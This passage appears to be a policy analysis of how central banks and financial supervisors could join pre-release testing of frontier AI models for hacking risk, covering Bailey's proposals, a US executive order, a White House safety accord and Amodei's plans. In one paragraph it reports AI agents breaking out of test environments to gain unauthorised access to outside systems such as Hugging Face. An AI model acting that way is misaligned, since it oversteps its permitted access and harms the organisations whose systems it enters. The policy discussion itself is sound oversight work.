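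Financial supervisors have no vote in these decisions. The Act gives them a role in overseeing high-risk uses of AI at financial firms, such as credit scoring, but the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027, including for cyber security. It will also work with the EU's cyber security agency on a secure platform for testing AI. The ECB could offer banking scenarios for both projects, probably without a change in the law.

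### Bailey's call for testing before release

*Growth and regulation*, Bailey's (2026) speech at London's Mansion House on 14 July, called for "much stronger co-ordination" in how authorities test frontier models before developers release them widely. Public authorities would test a new model first, followed by organisations across the critical national infrastructure, including banks, power companies and telecoms networks. He wanted countries to coordinate because they all depend on systems that cross borders. He repeated the call later that month in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*.

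In the first of Bailey's two stages, AISI could find out how good a model is at hacking. In the second, banks could find out what it does to their own systems and have a chance to repair some flaws before the public got the model. But he did not say how long either stage should last, or what should happen if a model did badly. Nor did he ask for the Bank of England to have a say in the decision to release a model. Without a rule for failed tests, coordinated testing gives early warning of problems, but the developer still decides when to release.

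In his letter to the G20 at the end of August, Bailey warned that many countries lack procedures for controlling how companies develop and release the most advanced models (quoted in The National, 2026). He asked governments to make supporting safe release and deployment a priority. The FSB (2026), which has no power over AI companies, added that it was looking at what it could do itself "within its mandate and expertise".

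The letter was more specific about banks. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists better vulnerability management, faster recovery, and the ability to rebuild critical systems and data from scratch. Bailey could give banks practical advice because central banks know how banks work and can check whether they follow it, but he had to ask other parts of government to act on AI developers.

### Voluntary access in the United States

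Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers can choose to give the government early access to their models. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing an AI model. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

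A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the two sides choose together, receive it. Under the order's wording, the public may have to wait longer, though some accounts describe the period as 30 days before general release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump had planned to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

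The order gives the US Treasury an unusually large role for a finance ministry. The Treasury helps design the access scheme and leads the creation of Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws, which is also meant to decide which patches should come first. Early access has made duplicate reports a bigger problem, because ten companies that scan the same open-source program may each report the same flaw to its maintainers. Gold Eagle could ease this by combining the reports.

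The order also directs officials to help community banks obtain cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it doesn't mention the Federal Reserve or any other bank supervisor, so supervisors' access to test results depends on arrangements elsewhere in government.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it could take a model out of use without a licensing law. Insurance Journal names Treasury Secretary Bessent as one of the key officials in the talks that followed. No other financial official is known to have been so closely involved in a decision about a particular model's release. But he took part as a member of the government, not under any law on financial supervision.

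Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises this approach as volatile. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Such a request can work faster than a law, but a foreign central bank cannot predict it or appeal against it.

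### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a two-page safety accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

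This structure resembles that of a bank, which also has internal controls, internal and external auditors, and board committees. But a bank also has a supervisor, who can read the auditors' findings and order the bank to fix the problems. The accord has no equivalent and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a similar summary of its terms.

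The companies have since agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming their internal safety teams, hiring an external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore sign a contract with an auditor by the December deadline and still release several models before the first audit report.

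The audits could be useful to financial supervisors who were able to see the results. For example, a supervisor could ask whether an auditor had tested the safeguards that separate a public model from its restricted version. Stan's account of the accord's deadlines doesn't mention one for publishing the audits or sharing them with other authorities.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. He compared frontier models to aircraft and said the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out his plan for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside AI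 companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

His focus on training matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when one of the models involved was not yet available to the public. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents.

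Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because Amodei's company could easily pay for outside tests that some of its rivals could not afford. If the tests cost $20 million per model (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%.

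Sacks's objection is about who would benefit from the rules, but a rule that helps Anthropic can also make banks safer. Legislators could reduce the unfair advantage by testing only the most capable models, having the government pay for the tests, and giving developers no say in what counts as a pass. Regulatory capture is harder to avoid with open-weight models. Their developers often earn little from each copy, and a company that sells closed models would gain a great deal if the law kept free alternatives off the market.

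Nothing in Amodei's plan is specific to finance. He would give the government the blocking power, and a central bank would have no special right to it.

### Speed, secrecy and foreign models

A review before release has to fit the pace at which companies replace their models. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that a frontier model had a shelf life of only two or three months. The workload for reviewers is easy to estimate:

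reviews under way = number of developers × days per review ÷ days between models

If five developers each release a model every 75 days and each review takes 30 days, an average of two reviews will be under way at any time. With the 90-day review in the draft American order, the average would be six, and each developer would have its next model ready before the review of its last one had finished. A reviewer with enough staff could handle this, but developers would have a strong reason to push for a shorter review or to avoid review.

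The estimate also supports Bailey's case for coordination. If the UK, the EU and the United States each took 30 days, testing a model one after another would delay its release by 90 days, compared with 30 if they shared the work or tested at the same time.

Thirty days may be enough to measure a model's abilities, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows that it is far too short to fix the flaws a model finds. Regulators who want a delay to protect banks would therefore have to use the time to get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. Banks will be almost as exposed after the 30 days as before if they spend them waiting for a test report.

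Secrecy makes that preparation harder. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for the government's early access to models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process for reviewing frontier AI. The groups are right that the rules of the review should be public, because nobody outside government can judge a process they cannot read. The case for keeping some of the results secret is stronger, because a report explaining how a model broke into a payment system would help thieves until someone fixed the weakness.

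AISI's approach is a workable compromise because it publishes how often a model succeeded in an attack but not how to carry the attack out. Bank supervisors are also used to handling confidential findings. During the year 2000 computer repairs, American regulators examined software suppliers and shared the results with the suppliers' bank customers. They could warn banks about a product they have in common in the same way.

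Open-weight models are the hardest case for any review system because nobody can recall them and their developers may be beyond regulators' legal powers. Many of the leading ones come from China, and Bailey told MPs that Chinese developers were some months behind but "not that far behind". An American or British review of Claude and GPT models would not have affected the attackers in South Korea, who reportedly used neither.

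A country could ban its companies from using an unreviewed foreign model, but criminals would ignore the ban. It could also make review a condition of selling in its market, as the EU could do by amending the AI Act. That would influence developers who want European customers but would have little effect on those who give their models away.

Foreign models are still worth testing, even after release. AISI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro came too late to affect the release, but it showed banks that attackers anywhere could now run a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. Reviewing closed models could provide this information earlier. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, test results for a new closed model forecast the hacking capabilities that every bank will soon face.

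### Three possible roles for financial supervisors

Financial supervisors could take part in a review of AI models in three ways, which differ greatly in how much power they involve.

| Role | What the supervisor would do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of test results | Use other bodies' tests to decide what banks should do | The Bank of England already works this way with AISI; Chatham House calls such information critical for regulators |
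| Contributor of finance-specific tests | Design tests based on banks' systems and work, and help to run them | Nobody has published a full proposal; Bailey's plan for tests across critical infrastructure comes closest |
| Holder of a veto | Decide whether a developer may release a model | No financial supervisor is publicly known to want it; Amodei would give the power to the government |

The first role costs little and needs no new law if developers and testers are willing to share their results. The results would be most useful if they arrived before release and showed which version the testers used and whether its safeguards were on. Even then, they would come from tests that were not designed for financial supervisors. AISI's ranges contain no bank ledger, and the American tests measure hacking in general.

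Supervisors could fill that gap by contributing tests. They know, for example, that a bank compares its records with those of other institutions at the end of the day, so a thief who changes an account balance also has to get past that check. A central bank could build a simulated payment network with such checks and let AISI run each new model against it. The results would be much more useful for assessing financial stability than another successful attack on an office network. Because the central bank understands payments and AISI understands AI, neither would need to recruit a whole new team. The same review could include the trading and advice scenarios that conduct supervisors need.

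This role also avoids most of the political dispute. Sacks would have little reason to object to free tests that any developer may use, and the American order already allows voluntary cooperation. The main obstacle is access, since developers would have to let foreign authorities test models that the US government may regard as a national security matter. The international coordination Bailey has requested depends heavily on US agreement.

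There is little case for giving financial supervisors a veto over the release of AI models. Regulators could hold up Facebook's Libra because it needed a licence to handle payments, but AI models have many uses outside finance, such as writing software and helping doctors, that are outside a central bank's expertise. A bank supervisor with a veto would have to weigh the risk of an attack on a payment system against the benefits of those uses. It would probably refuse too often, because the public would blame it for an attack that used a model it had approved but would rarely notice the benefits of a model it had blocked. If a government wants the power to stop a release, an authority with a broader remit should hold it, and financial supervisors should be able to give that authority evidence.

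Supervisors can do more with the powers they already have over banks. According to Crisanto and colleagues, New York's guidance on periods of heightened cyber threat already lists the release of frontier models that materially change the risk as a possible cause of such periods. A supervisor could also specify the trigger in advance. For instance, if any model completed an attack on a test network with active defenders, every large bank would have a week to shorten its deadline for critical patches. The developer would not need a licence or have to cooperate, and the rule would work just as well for an open-weight model from abroad.
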